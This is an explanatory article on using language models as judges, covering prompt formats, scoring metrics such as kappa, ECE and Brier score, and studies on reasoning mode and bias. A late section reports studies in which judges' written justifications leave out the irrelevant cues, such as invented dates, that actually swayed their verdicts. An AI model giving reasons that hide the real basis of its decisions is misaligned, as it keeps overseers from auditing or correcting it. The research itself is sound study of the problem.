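# Asking an LLM judge to explain, answer the task first or state its confidence: effects on accuracy and calibration

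## How a language model is used as a judge and how its verdicts are scored

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade a response, usually another model's, or to choose between several. It reads the task and each response, and ends with a verdict: a score, a choice, or a label such as "correct". According to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), developers use these verdicts as reward signals when they train new models and as rankings when they decide which model to deploy. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, also lists judges that pick relevant documents for a search system or the most feasible of several plans.

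Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a response shares with a reference text. They work badly for open-ended writing, because two good travel blog posts may share very few words. Human raters judge such writing well but are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed strong language models as a cheaper substitute that can also give reasons. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), the cost per thousand pairwise verdicts ranged from 0.31 to 7.28 dollars across five models from 2026.

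The judge's prompt can ask for an explanation, the judge's own answer to the task or a confidence figure along with the verdict, and it can include graded examples. Each of these changes the text available to the model when it gives its verdict, or the information the user receives.

### One task in two formats

In an arithmetic problem adapted from one that Zheng and colleagues used, a customer buys five novels at 20 dollars each, three history books at 30 dollars each and two philosophy books at 45 dollars each. The task is to find the total cost.

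> **Response A:** The total is 280 dollars.
>
> **Response B:** The novels cost 5 × 20 = 100 dollars, the history books 3 × 30 = 90 dollars and the philosophy books 2 × 45 = 90 dollars. Together that makes 295 dollars.

Response A gives the right answer but shows no working. Response B looks more thorough and has every subtotal right, but gets the last addition wrong. GPT-4 made this same mistake in 2023 while judging two wrong answers to this sum, although it correctly got 280 when it solved the sum on its own.

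In pointwise scoring the judge sees one response at a time:

> Rate the response to this question from 1 to 10 for correctness and helpfulness. Reply with the number only.

The user runs this once for Response A and once for Response B, then compares the scores. A judge that overlooks the addition might give A a 7 because it is bare and B a 9.

In pairwise comparison the judge sees both:

> Here are a question and two responses. Which response is better? Reply with "A" or "B" only.

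Li and colleagues write pointwise and pairwise judging as one function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate responses and R is the result. The format is pointwise when n = 1, pairwise when n = 2 and listwise when n is larger. For ten models, pointwise judging takes ten calls per question, while pairwise judging takes 45, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. But Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores can miss small differences between two responses and may shift when the user changes the judge model.

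### What else the prompt can request

Both prompts above produce a direct verdict, with no written reasoning before it. The table shows the pairwise prompt with one addition at a time and a reply each version might produce.

| Practice | What the user adds to the prompt | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | Nothing | A |
| Explanation-first judging | "Compare the responses in a few sentences, then give your verdict." | B's subtotals are right, but they add up to 280, not 295. A has the correct total. Verdict: A |
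| Answer-first judging | "Solve the problem yourself, then give your verdict." | 100 + 90 + 90 = 280. Verdict: A |
| Stated confidence | "After your verdict, give the probability that it is right." | A, 0.9 |
| Few-shot examples | "Question: What is 15% of 60? Response A: 6. Response B: 9. Verdict: B." | A |

(Except with the few-shot examples, which leave the reply format alone, the user also has to relax the instruction to reply with a letter only.)

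Prompts in actual use tend to combine these. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reprints the prompts of several well-known judges. The plainest forbids any explanation. The prompt of the Arena-Hard leaderboard, a public ranking of chat models, tells the judge to write its own answer first, then compare both responses with it and correct their mistakes, and then choose one of five verdicts from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". Comparing those two prompts therefore means changing the explanation, the judge's own answer and the verdict scale all at once.

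Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before replying, often out of the user's sight. Such a model can reason at length before its verdict even when the prompt demands only a letter, so its "direct verdict" differs from a direct verdict in 2023. Two of the seven LLM judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested could not run without this hidden reasoning, so they set it to low effort.

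### Why the order of writing matters

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and that token joins the text on which the next step depends. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the standard formula for the probability of a whole output y, given a prompt x:

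$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $y_1$ is the first token of the output and $y_T$ is the last. Each factor depends on the prompt and on the tokens the model has already written.

When the judge gives a direct verdict on the bookshop sum, its first token is the verdict. If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "A" and 0.4 to "B" for that token, those two numbers are its score distribution. A user with access to token probabilities can read them without the model generating any more text.

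Now let the judge write an explanation e before the verdict v. The relevant quantity becomes p(v | x, e). If the explanation contains "100 + 90 + 90 = 280", the token "A" becomes very likely. If it contains "Response B shows its working, so the customer can check it", the token "B" does. Across all the explanations that the model might have written, the chance of a given verdict is

$$p(v \mid x) = \sum_{e} p(e \mid x)\, p(v \mid x, e)$$

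but a single run draws only one explanation, and the verdict follows from that one. So the extra text can rescue a verdict or sink it. The same goes for the judge's own answer in answer-first judging, with the added wrinkle that in a single prompt the model has already read both candidates when it starts to solve the task.

Text that a judge generates after its verdict cannot change that verdict. JudgeLM, a family of models trained specifically for judging, outputs its two scores first and a justification afterwards, so Tan and colleagues could stop it after 16 tokens without losing anything they needed. A confidence figure given after the verdict cannot change it either, but the request for that figure might, because it is in the prompt.

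### Two kinds of right answer

Researchers score a judge by comparing its verdicts with a reference. The reference can be human preference, which is collected by having people vote on the same responses, or verifiable correctness, which is checked against a fact, a calculation or a program test regardless of what people prefer. These two references can disagree on the bookshop sum. A is the better response because its arithmetic is correct, but hurried raters might well vote for B because it looks like more work.

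MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question set, uses human preference as the standard for scoring a judge's verdicts. It has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics, and about 3,000 votes from 58 raters, mostly graduate students.

JudgeBench labels responses by verifiable correctness because Tan and colleagues thought crowd raters unreliable on hard problems, where they may favour whichever response is longer or sounds plausible. They took difficult questions with known answers, sampled several responses to each from GPT-4o, and kept the questions that drew both correct and incorrect ones. From these they formed 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Because the same model wrote both responses in each pair, their style gives few clues about which is correct. Their average lengths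 are also almost equal, at 562 tokens for correct responses and 561 for incorrect ones.

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) designed *RewardBench* for reward models, which output a number for each response, but it also works for LLM judges. Each of its 2,985 core cases has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The labels are mostly based on verifiable correctness, with some human and model judgement. In the coding cases the rejected response has a bug, and in the mathematics cases it has an error. In many safety cases the chosen response is a refusal, which is a matter of policy more than fact, and some of the chat cases come from MT-Bench ratings.

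*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, uses new prompts collected from people and reports that models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original. Part of the drop may come from the format. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), most of the 1,865 cases have one chosen and three rejected responses, so guessing scores 25% on them instead of 50%.

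JudgeBench presents each pair to the judge in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders on only a quarter of the pairs, so the 50% baseline that Tan and colleagues use for random guessing is too high. Scores also depend heavily on the judge model. With the Arena-Hard prompt, Tan and colleagues measured 57% for GPT-4o and 81% for o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length and was run at its high effort setting. Both models are now old, so neither figure describes a current judge.

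People often disagree about which response is better, which limits how accurately a judge can predict their preferences. For this reason, Lambert and colleagues put the best achievable accuracy on some older preference datasets at only 60 to 70%. When neither response is objectively wrong, a judge that disagrees with the majority vote has not necessarily made a mistake.

### Agreement, kappa and position consistency

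When correctness can be verified, verdicts are usually scored by accuracy, the share that are right. When they are compared with human preferences, the usual measure is agreement, which Zheng and colleagues define as the chance that a randomly chosen judge and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. In their best-known result, from 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time, excluding ties. When ties are included and contradictory verdicts count as ties, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. The 85% figure is based on 859 of 1,343 votes, so it excludes more than a third of the comparisons, probably the close ones.

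Raw agreement also flatters a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose people mark 80 of 100 responses as correct, and a useless judge marks all 100 as correct. Agreement is 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. For the useless judge, $p_e$ = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) follows a common convention from Landis and Koch, under which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

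Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score considerably. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites one study where raw agreement was 0.80 but kappa was 0.59 on the same data, because one rating category dominated. Across the ten studies in the review that reported kappa, the median was 0.78.

For numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation instead, which doesn't show whether a judge consistently scores too high or too low. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the example of a judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low. Its correlation with human scores can be 0.95 while its kappa is 0.45. That judge may be fine for ranking models, but it isn't suitable for deciding whether a response meets a fixed threshold.

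Position consistency can be measured without right answers, by showing the judge the same two responses in both orders and checking whether it prefers the same one each time. A judge that picks whichever response comes first both times is choosing by position.

Estimates of how consistent current judges are vary with the study and the material judged. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the responses in 439 pairs and subtracted the verdict changes that occur when the same prompt is run twice. Beyond that noise, the swap changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the five LLM judges of 2026, against 37 and 21 for two judges of 2024. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between news summaries of nearly equal length, without allowing ties. The swap reversed between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53%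 (DeepSeek-V3.1) of the preferences. Their judges were older models, which explains some of the gap between the studies. Their pairs were also very closely matched, and a judge that must choose between two equally good summaries has little except position to base its choice on.

Consistency does not measure accuracy. A judge that always picks the longer response would choose the same answer to the bookshop sum in both orders, and it would be wrong both times.

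### Calibration

Accuracy and agreement count every verdict equally, so they don't show which ones to trust. A user also needs a calibrated confidence for each verdict. A judge is calibrated if its verdicts at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Where the ground truth is human preference, a verdict is right if it matches the human label.

A judge's confidence can come from the score distribution or from a number the judge writes out, called its stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that the two are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on the other.

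The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N verdicts into B bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by the number of verdicts $n_b$ in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

The Brier score skips the bins. It takes the stated probability $p_i$ that each verdict is right and the outcome $y_i$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and averages the squared difference:

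$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts, all at 0.9 confidence, and seven are right. All ten fall in one bin, so the gap is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2. Each right verdict adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. If the judge gives the same ten verdicts at 0.7 confidence, the gap is 0 and the Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Accuracy is 70% in both cases because the verdicts are the same.

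| Confidence on the ten verdicts | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all ten | 70% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 on all ten | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 on four, all right; 0.5 on six, three right | 70% | 0 | 0.15 |

The third row shows why ECE alone is not enough. A judge that gives 0.7 every time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't indicate which three verdicts are wrong. The judge in the third row has the same ECE, but all its errors are among the six verdicts at 0.5, so a person could check just those. Only the Brier score distinguishes the two judges. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that, in general, always predicting the overall accuracy can push ECE towards zero, whereas the Brier score is lowest only when the probabilities match the true frequencies. ECE also changes with the choice of bins.

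Differences of this size occur in real systems. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, most of them language models retrained to return only a probability for each allowed answer. On a set of varied user questions, Tev1 was right 66% of the time, with an ECE of 0.09 and a Brier score of 0.21. Solar Decide was right 67% of the time, but its average confidence was 90%, its ECE was 0.25 and its Brier score was 0.28. The labels came from preference datasets in which some rejected responses may be as good as the chosen ones, so label noise could account for a little of Solar Decide's overconfidence, though Tev1 was scored against the same labels.

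## The case for making the judge reason before its verdict

The argument for having a judge explain before giving its verdict is that the written analysis provides intermediate results to work from. If the judge can reply only with a letter, it has to do the whole bookshop sum in the computation that produces one token. Writing first lets it do the sum in small steps, each of which can use the results of earlier ones.

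Researchers took the idea from chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers to reasoning problems by having it write out the steps. Zheng and colleagues applied it to judging in 2023. A later version of the argument also covers bias. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) write in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* that a judge that reasons first seems better able to ignore surface features, such as the length or order of the responses, and judge their substance.

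A justification written after the verdict comes too late to help in this way, but it can still expose a mistake. A reader who sees "B" followed by a total of 280 knows that something went wrong and can run the judge again. Asking for a justification may also shift the verdict, and in one 2023 experiment this effect seems to have been larger than the effect of reasoning first.

### G-Eval's generated steps

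*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential method that scores summaries and chatbot replies with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its description includes "chain of thought", but the judge does not reason about each response. The user writes a description of the task and a criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, and adds the line "Evaluation Steps:". The model continues with a numbered list: read the article and find its main points, compare the summary with them, and assign a score. That same list then goes into the prompt for every summary.

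G-Eval's prompt ends with a form marked "scores ONLY", so the judge writes a number without any analysis of the summary. In one of the published prompts, the generated steps ask for a brief explanation of the rating, but the form rules it out. G-Eval therefore gives a direct verdict from a more detailed prompt.

Its other idea was to use the whole score distribution. Liu and colleagues had noticed that judges give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, and that one number, often 3 out of 5, tends to dominate. They therefore weighted each possible score $s_i$ by its probability:

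$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.1 to a score of 2, 0.6 to a 3 and 0.3 to a 4, the weighted score is 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.2, which separates the summary from others it would otherwise tie with at 3. GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 replies and used the frequency of each score instead. The weighting needs the probability to be spread over several scores, and a written explanation can remove that spread.

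They tested the method on SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of 100 news articles with human ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The average rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.514 with GPT-4, compared with 0.165 for the word-overlap metric ROUGE-L. Removing the generated steps lowered GPT-4's correlation only to 0.500, and removing the probability weighting instead lowered it to 0.502. Asking for a score from 1 to 5 with no criteria or steps still gave 0.479. Most of the improvement over older metrics therefore came from using GPT-4, and the generated steps added very little.

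Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested whether that small gain was real. They ran ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) with and without the generated steps, asking for only a number. On SummEval, the steps raised the correlation for coherence, consistency and relevance but lowered it for fluency, from 0.361 to 0.319. On Topical-Chat, a set of 360 rated chatbot replies, the steps made no significant difference to the correlation for three of the four qualities. For the fourth, whether a reply sticks to the facts supplied, the correlation fell from 0.358 to 0.311. Chiang and Lee were not surprised, because the generated steps often only paraphrase the criteria already in the prompt.

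### Explaining before or after the rating

Chiang and Lee then varied what ChatGPT had to write about each text. The "score only" prompt allowed only a number. "Free text" asked how coherent (or fluent, and so on) the sample was and let ChatGPT reply in any form. "Rate-explain" asked for a number and then an explanation, while "analyze-rate" asked for an analysis and then a number. None of the four prompts included G-Eval's generated steps. They averaged 20 sampled ratings for each text and correlated these averages with the average human ratings. The last column below is the unweighted mean across the four SummEval qualities.

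| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.35 |
| Free text | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 | 0.43 |
| Rate, then explain | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.50 |
| Analyse, then rate | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.52 |

Analysing first has the best mean, which fits the argument for explanation-first judging. But rating first and explaining afterwards does nearly as well, achieving about 85% of the improvement from the worst prompt to the best, even though the rating cannot depend on an explanation that comes after it. Chiang and Lee found neither order significantly better and recommended only that users always ask ChatGPT to explain or analyse.

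Chiang and Lee suggest that asking for an explanation helps even when it comes after the rating, because the prompt steers the model towards ratings that are easy to explain, and these tend to be the ratings people give. That may be right, but the free-text results point to a simpler reason. Most of the free-text replies were a single number, like the score-only replies, yet the free-text ratings matched human ratings better than the score-only ratings did on three of the four qualities. Perhaps "score only" was a bad instruction for this model, in which case part of the apparent benefit of explaining comes from dropping that instruction.

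The results on Topical-Chat can't establish whether analysing first is better than rating first. Analysing first has the higher correlation on all four qualities, by as much as 0.725 to 0.580. However, its figures are identical under two ways of calculating the correlation, while the figures for every other prompt change. This suggests a copying error.

Chiang and Lee found that both kinds of explanation made the judge less sensitive to sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. When they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, the coherence correlation fell from 0.450 to 0.356 with the G-Eval prompt, but only from 0.635 to 0.589 with analysis first.

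They also found a risk in analysing first. The fluency prompt that Liu and colleagues released used a 1-to-3 scale and its own criteria, whereas SummEval's human raters had used a 1-to-5 scale and different criteria. With that prompt, the judge's scores matched the human ratings much less well when it analysed first, probably because a judge that writes an analysis sticks more closely to the criteria it is given. A user who wants explanations should therefore first check that the criteria match the ones the human raters used.

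All of this evidence comes from one long-outdated model on two tasks where the standard is human opinion. Rating a summary's coherence involves few intermediate results that a judge could compute and reuse, while arithmetic involves many, so the case for reasoning first should be stronger for arithmetic.

### The chain-of-thought judge in MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues tried it on ten mathematics questions, with two responses to each and both orders, which made 20 verdicts. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. Their default prompt led to 14 failures in 20. A chain-of-thought prompt, which told GPT-4 to solve the problem step by step, compare both responses with its own solution and correct any mistakes before choosing, cut this to 6. (A solution that GPT-4 had written in a separate call, without seeing the responses, cut it to 3.)

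The default prompt in this experiment already asked for a short explanation before the verdict, so the experiment compared two kinds of written analysis. The judge did better when it answered the question itself first. Later authors often cite this as evidence that explaining beats giving a direct verdict, which the experiment didn't test. The result suggests that the content of the analysis matters more than its presence, though the numbers are rough because there were only ten questions.

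An explanation can come before the verdict and still be useless, as the published transcript for the bookshop sum shows. GPT-4 declares the response with 295 correct in its first sentence, and only then lists 100, 90 and 90 dollars and wrongly adds them up to 295. It gives its formal verdict at the end, as the prompt required, but the working before it only justifies a choice GPT-4 had already made. Intermediate checks can help only if the prompt puts them before any statement of preference. The chain-of-thought prompt does that, but Zheng and colleagues still saw GPT-4 repeat the candidates' mistakes in many of its solutions.

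### Reasoning mode on and off

In 2023 the only way to get a judge to reason before its verdict was to ask for it in the prompt. Models with a reasoning mode allow a cleaner comparison, because the user can turn reasoning on or off without changing the prompt. Jayarao and colleagues made this comparison with three small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They ran each model on RewardBench and presented every pair of responses in both orders.

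They also tried to improve the judge with reasoning off. They either added something to the prompt or combined three runs. The additions were three, five or seven graded examples, a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a rubric tailored to each part of the benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 4B model. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations relative to the plain prompt with reasoning off.

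| 4B judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Off, three runs combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Off, seven graded examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Off, rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Off, reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
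| Reasoning on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Reasoning mode raised average accuracy by about 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the compute. Adding seven graded examples to the prompt raised it by 4.5 points and used 8.2 times the compute, because the model has to reread all seven for every verdict. With reasoning mode, though, the user waits longer than the factor of 1.8 suggests, because a model can read a long prompt in parallel but has to write its reasoning one token at a time.

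As expected from this argument, accuracy rose most on cases where the judge can find an error by working through the steps. It rose by 19 points in the Reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and coding cases. It rose almost as much on Chat Hard, where the two responses differ in subtle ways. On ordinary Chat, accuracy was already so high that it could hardly improve. Reasoning also led the judge to get some cases wrong that it would otherwise have got right. On Chat Hard, the judge was right only with reasoning on in 22.5% of cases and only with it off in 4.0%.

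Safety is the exception. A rubric without reasoning reached 95.3% there, against 87.7% for reasoning without a rubric, and even the graded examples and the reference answer did better than reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues' explanation is that whether a refusal is correct depends on a policy, which a judge can't work out by reasoning if it isn't in the prompt. Their rubrics supply the policy by stating what a proper refusal contains, which kinds of hedging count against a response, and when refusing a harmless request is a mistake. Their comparison does not include a judge with both a rubric and reasoning mode, which would be the obvious thing to try.

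They repeated the basic comparison on a fifth of M-RewardBench, a translated version covering 23 languages. Accuracy rose in every language, and the average went from 75.6% to 84.5%.

### Resistance to irrelevant cues

Jayarao and colleagues also tested the second part of the argument, that reasoning protects a judge from surface features. They changed each of 1,000 RewardBench cases in a way that should not affect the verdict, then measured how often the 4B model's verdict stayed the same.

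| Change to the case | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the responses | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| State that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Name Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert as the author | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Give the author a demographic identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Add an irrelevant remark, such as that the author volunteers at an animal shelter | 89.2% | 93.8% |
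| Make the rejected response longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

The average rises from about 85% to 91%, though naming the author changed slightly more verdicts on Chat Hard with reasoning than without it. Some of the gain probably comes from higher accuracy alone, because a judge that has worked out which response contains the error is less likely to be swayed by order or length. In the Reasoning category, where accuracy rose most, position consistency went from 76% to 96%. This suggests that reasoning will reduce these biases less in tasks where there is nothing to work out.

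### Where the evidence for reasoning mode runs out

The smallest model's results show that reasoning helps only when the judge already has some ability at the task. With reasoning on, the 0.6B judge scored 46.6% on Chat Hard and 48.1% on Safety, barely more than with it off and below the 50% expected from guessing. Jayarao and colleagues describe this as worse than random, but it is more likely that the model was guessing and sometimes failed to give a verdict. It left out the verdict marker in 7% of Chat Hard cases, and if those count as errors, guessing on the rest would yield 46.5%. The same model gained about 19 points each on Chat and Reasoning from reasoning mode, so a judge can be too weak to benefit on one kind of task and still benefit on another.

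The study covers three small models from a single family, all now more than a year old. A much larger judge may get many of the Chat Hard pairs right with reasoning off, and so have less to gain from turning it on. The 4B model already reaches 96% in two of the four categories, which leaves little room on RewardBench for further improvement. The switch turns on a behaviour that Alibaba trained into the models, so the ten-point gain may not carry over when a user just adds "explain your reasoning first" to another model's prompt.

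### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Explanations also let people check a judge's verdict. Zheng and colleagues counted explainability as one of the two main advantages of LLM judges, along with scale. A person who reads "100 + 90 + 90 = 295" can spot the error and overrule the verdict, which they couldn't do from a bare "B". Explanations can change people's minds too. When raters in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgement. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Those figures measure how persuasive GPT-4 was, not whether the new choices were better.

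Auditing of this kind works well only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict. There is good evidence that justifications written after the verdict often give other reasons. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of responses and then swapped the labels. Six judges compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. With factual explanations, GPT-4o picked the first response 30 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950 than when the dates were reversed. With creative texts, the shift for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points. Neither model mentioned the dates in any of its justifications. An earlier study with the same kind of labels, *The Silent Judge* (2025), also found justifications that never mentioned them.

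On the factual questions, two of the six judges often mentioned the dates, Qwen3-235B in 57% of its reasons and Gemma 3 27B in 46%. Their verdicts still shifted by 32 and 37 points, so mentioning the dates did not remove their influence.

The judges in this experiment returned a small record with the choice first and the reason second, so every reason was a justification after the fact. The results therefore give grounds for distrusting such justifications, but they don't show whether reasons written before the verdict are more honest.

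Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, come closer to that question. They call a judge cue-invariant if irrelevant labels C change neither its ranking r nor its explanation, given the same texts X. For the ranking this means

$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X)$$

Their judges compared pairs of summaries, one from a language model and one from an older program that extracts sentences from the source. The researchers showed each pair without labels, with true labels, with the labels swapped, and with an impressive but meaningless badge. One of their measures is how much the explanation changed in pairs where the false labels left the verdict unchanged. If the reasons change but the verdict doesn't, at least some of those reasons did not decide the verdict.

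Tapwal and colleagues compared three ways of prompting the judge. In the first, the judge chooses and then explains its choice. In the second, it reasons through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before it decides. The third, called Proof-Before-Preference, takes several turns. The judge first writes a note on each summary for each criterion, citing passages from the source, and may not edit these notes later. It then assigns scores from the notes alone, and the scores determine the ranking. Tapwal and colleagues report that Proof-Before-Preference made the judges markedly more stable against misleading labels than the other two prompts did.

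The argument for reasoning first assumes that the judge will base its verdict on the evidence it has written down, and locking the notes forces it to do so. The notes may still be unfair, because a judge that sees the labels while taking notes may look harder for faults in one summary. Stable verdicts can also be wrong.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and two Chinese universities, compared judges' reasons with those of human raters and found that some judges reached correct verdicts for incorrect reasons. Training that rewarded only correct verdicts made the judges' reasons match the human ones less closely. A judge rewarded for both correct verdicts and matching reasons scored 82% on JudgeBench. Across JudgeBench and a second benchmark, it beat judges trained on verdicts alone by an average of 5 points. Reasons and verdicts can therefore improve together,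 at least when a developer trains for both. However, a judge can give the same reasons as a person without having used them to reach its verdict.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) directly tested how much the answers of reasoning models in general depend on their written reasoning. It found that rewarding only correct final answers can raise accuracy without increasing that dependence. Fine-tuning on a small set of expert reasoning, or adding a reward for reasoning that the model uses, corrected this.

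The Qwen3 results show that switching reasoning on changes many verdicts, so the extra text clearly affects them. A user who can edit the judge's output can also test whether a particular reason decided a verdict. In the bookshop case, the user would change the total in the explanation from 280 to 295, delete the verdict and let the model continue from there. If it still prefers the response that gives 280, the sum did not decide the verdict.

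## The case for a direct verdict read as probabilities

A judge that replies "7" has usually given some probability to 6 and 8 as well. Most comparisons between explanation-first judging and direct verdicts use only the printed score. A direct verdict gives much more information to a user who also reads the probabilities of the other scores, but most of those probabilities tend to fall close to zero when the judge writes an explanation first.

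### The mode and the mean

Suppose a judge scores two responses from 1 to 10 and assigns these probabilities:

| | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.4 |
| Response B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 7 | 6.6 |

Suppose a judge scoring response A puts a probability of 0.6 on a 7 and 0.4 on an 8, and for response B puts 0.6 on a 7 and 0.4 on a 6. Software that always picks the most likely token prints the mode, which is 7 for both, so the responses tie. Weighting each score by its probability, as G-Eval does, gives a mean of 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4 for A and 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6 for B. The means show that the judge leans towards A, which can't be seen from the printed scores.

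One way to measure how strong that lean is would be to draw a score at random for each response. Both draws are 7 with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and A's score is higher in every other case. If ties are split evenly, A wins with probability 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compare eight ways of turning two score distributions into a preference. This "probability of superiority" is one of them. Their version of the mean also takes the spread of the scores into account:

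$$\frac{\mathbb{E}(X_A - X_B)}{\mathbb{E}|X_A - X_B| + \sigma(X_A - X_B)}$$

Here $X_A$ and $X_B$ are the two scores and σ is the standard deviation. The result runs from −1 (B is certainly better) to 1 (A is certainly better). In the example it is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.69) = 0.54, or 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing the modes gives 0, or 0.5 on the same scale.

### Why an explanation narrows the distribution

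When a judge explains first, the probability of each score is an average over all the explanations it could write, weighted by how likely each one is. A single run gives the probabilities after only one explanation, so it leaves out the scores the judge would have given after a different one, even if that explanation was almost as likely.

Response B to the bookshop sum gives 295 instead of 280. Suppose half of the judge's possible explanations identify the mistake and lead to a score of 3 (with probability 0.9) or 4 (0.1), while the other half miss it and lead to a 9 (0.9) or an 8 (0.1). Over all explanations, the mean score is 6.0, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. After any one explanation, the mean is either 3.1 or 8.9, with a standard deviation of only 0.3, so the judge looks almost certain whether or not the explanation identified the mistake.

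A standard identity for the variance separates the two sources of spread:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}_e[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid e)] + \mathrm{Var}_e(\mathbb{E}[S \mid e])$$

The first term, 0.09 in the example, is the spread that remains after an explanation. The second, 8.41, is the spread between explanations, which a single run doesn't show.

The user can recover the judge's overall score distribution by sampling several explanations and averaging the distributions that follow them. If Response A reliably gets a 7, a single run ranks B above A half the time, when the judge misses B's mistake. With ten runs, B ranks higher only if at least seven of them miss the mistake, which happens 17% of the time. But the judge has to write ten explanations, whereas a direct verdict takes one token.

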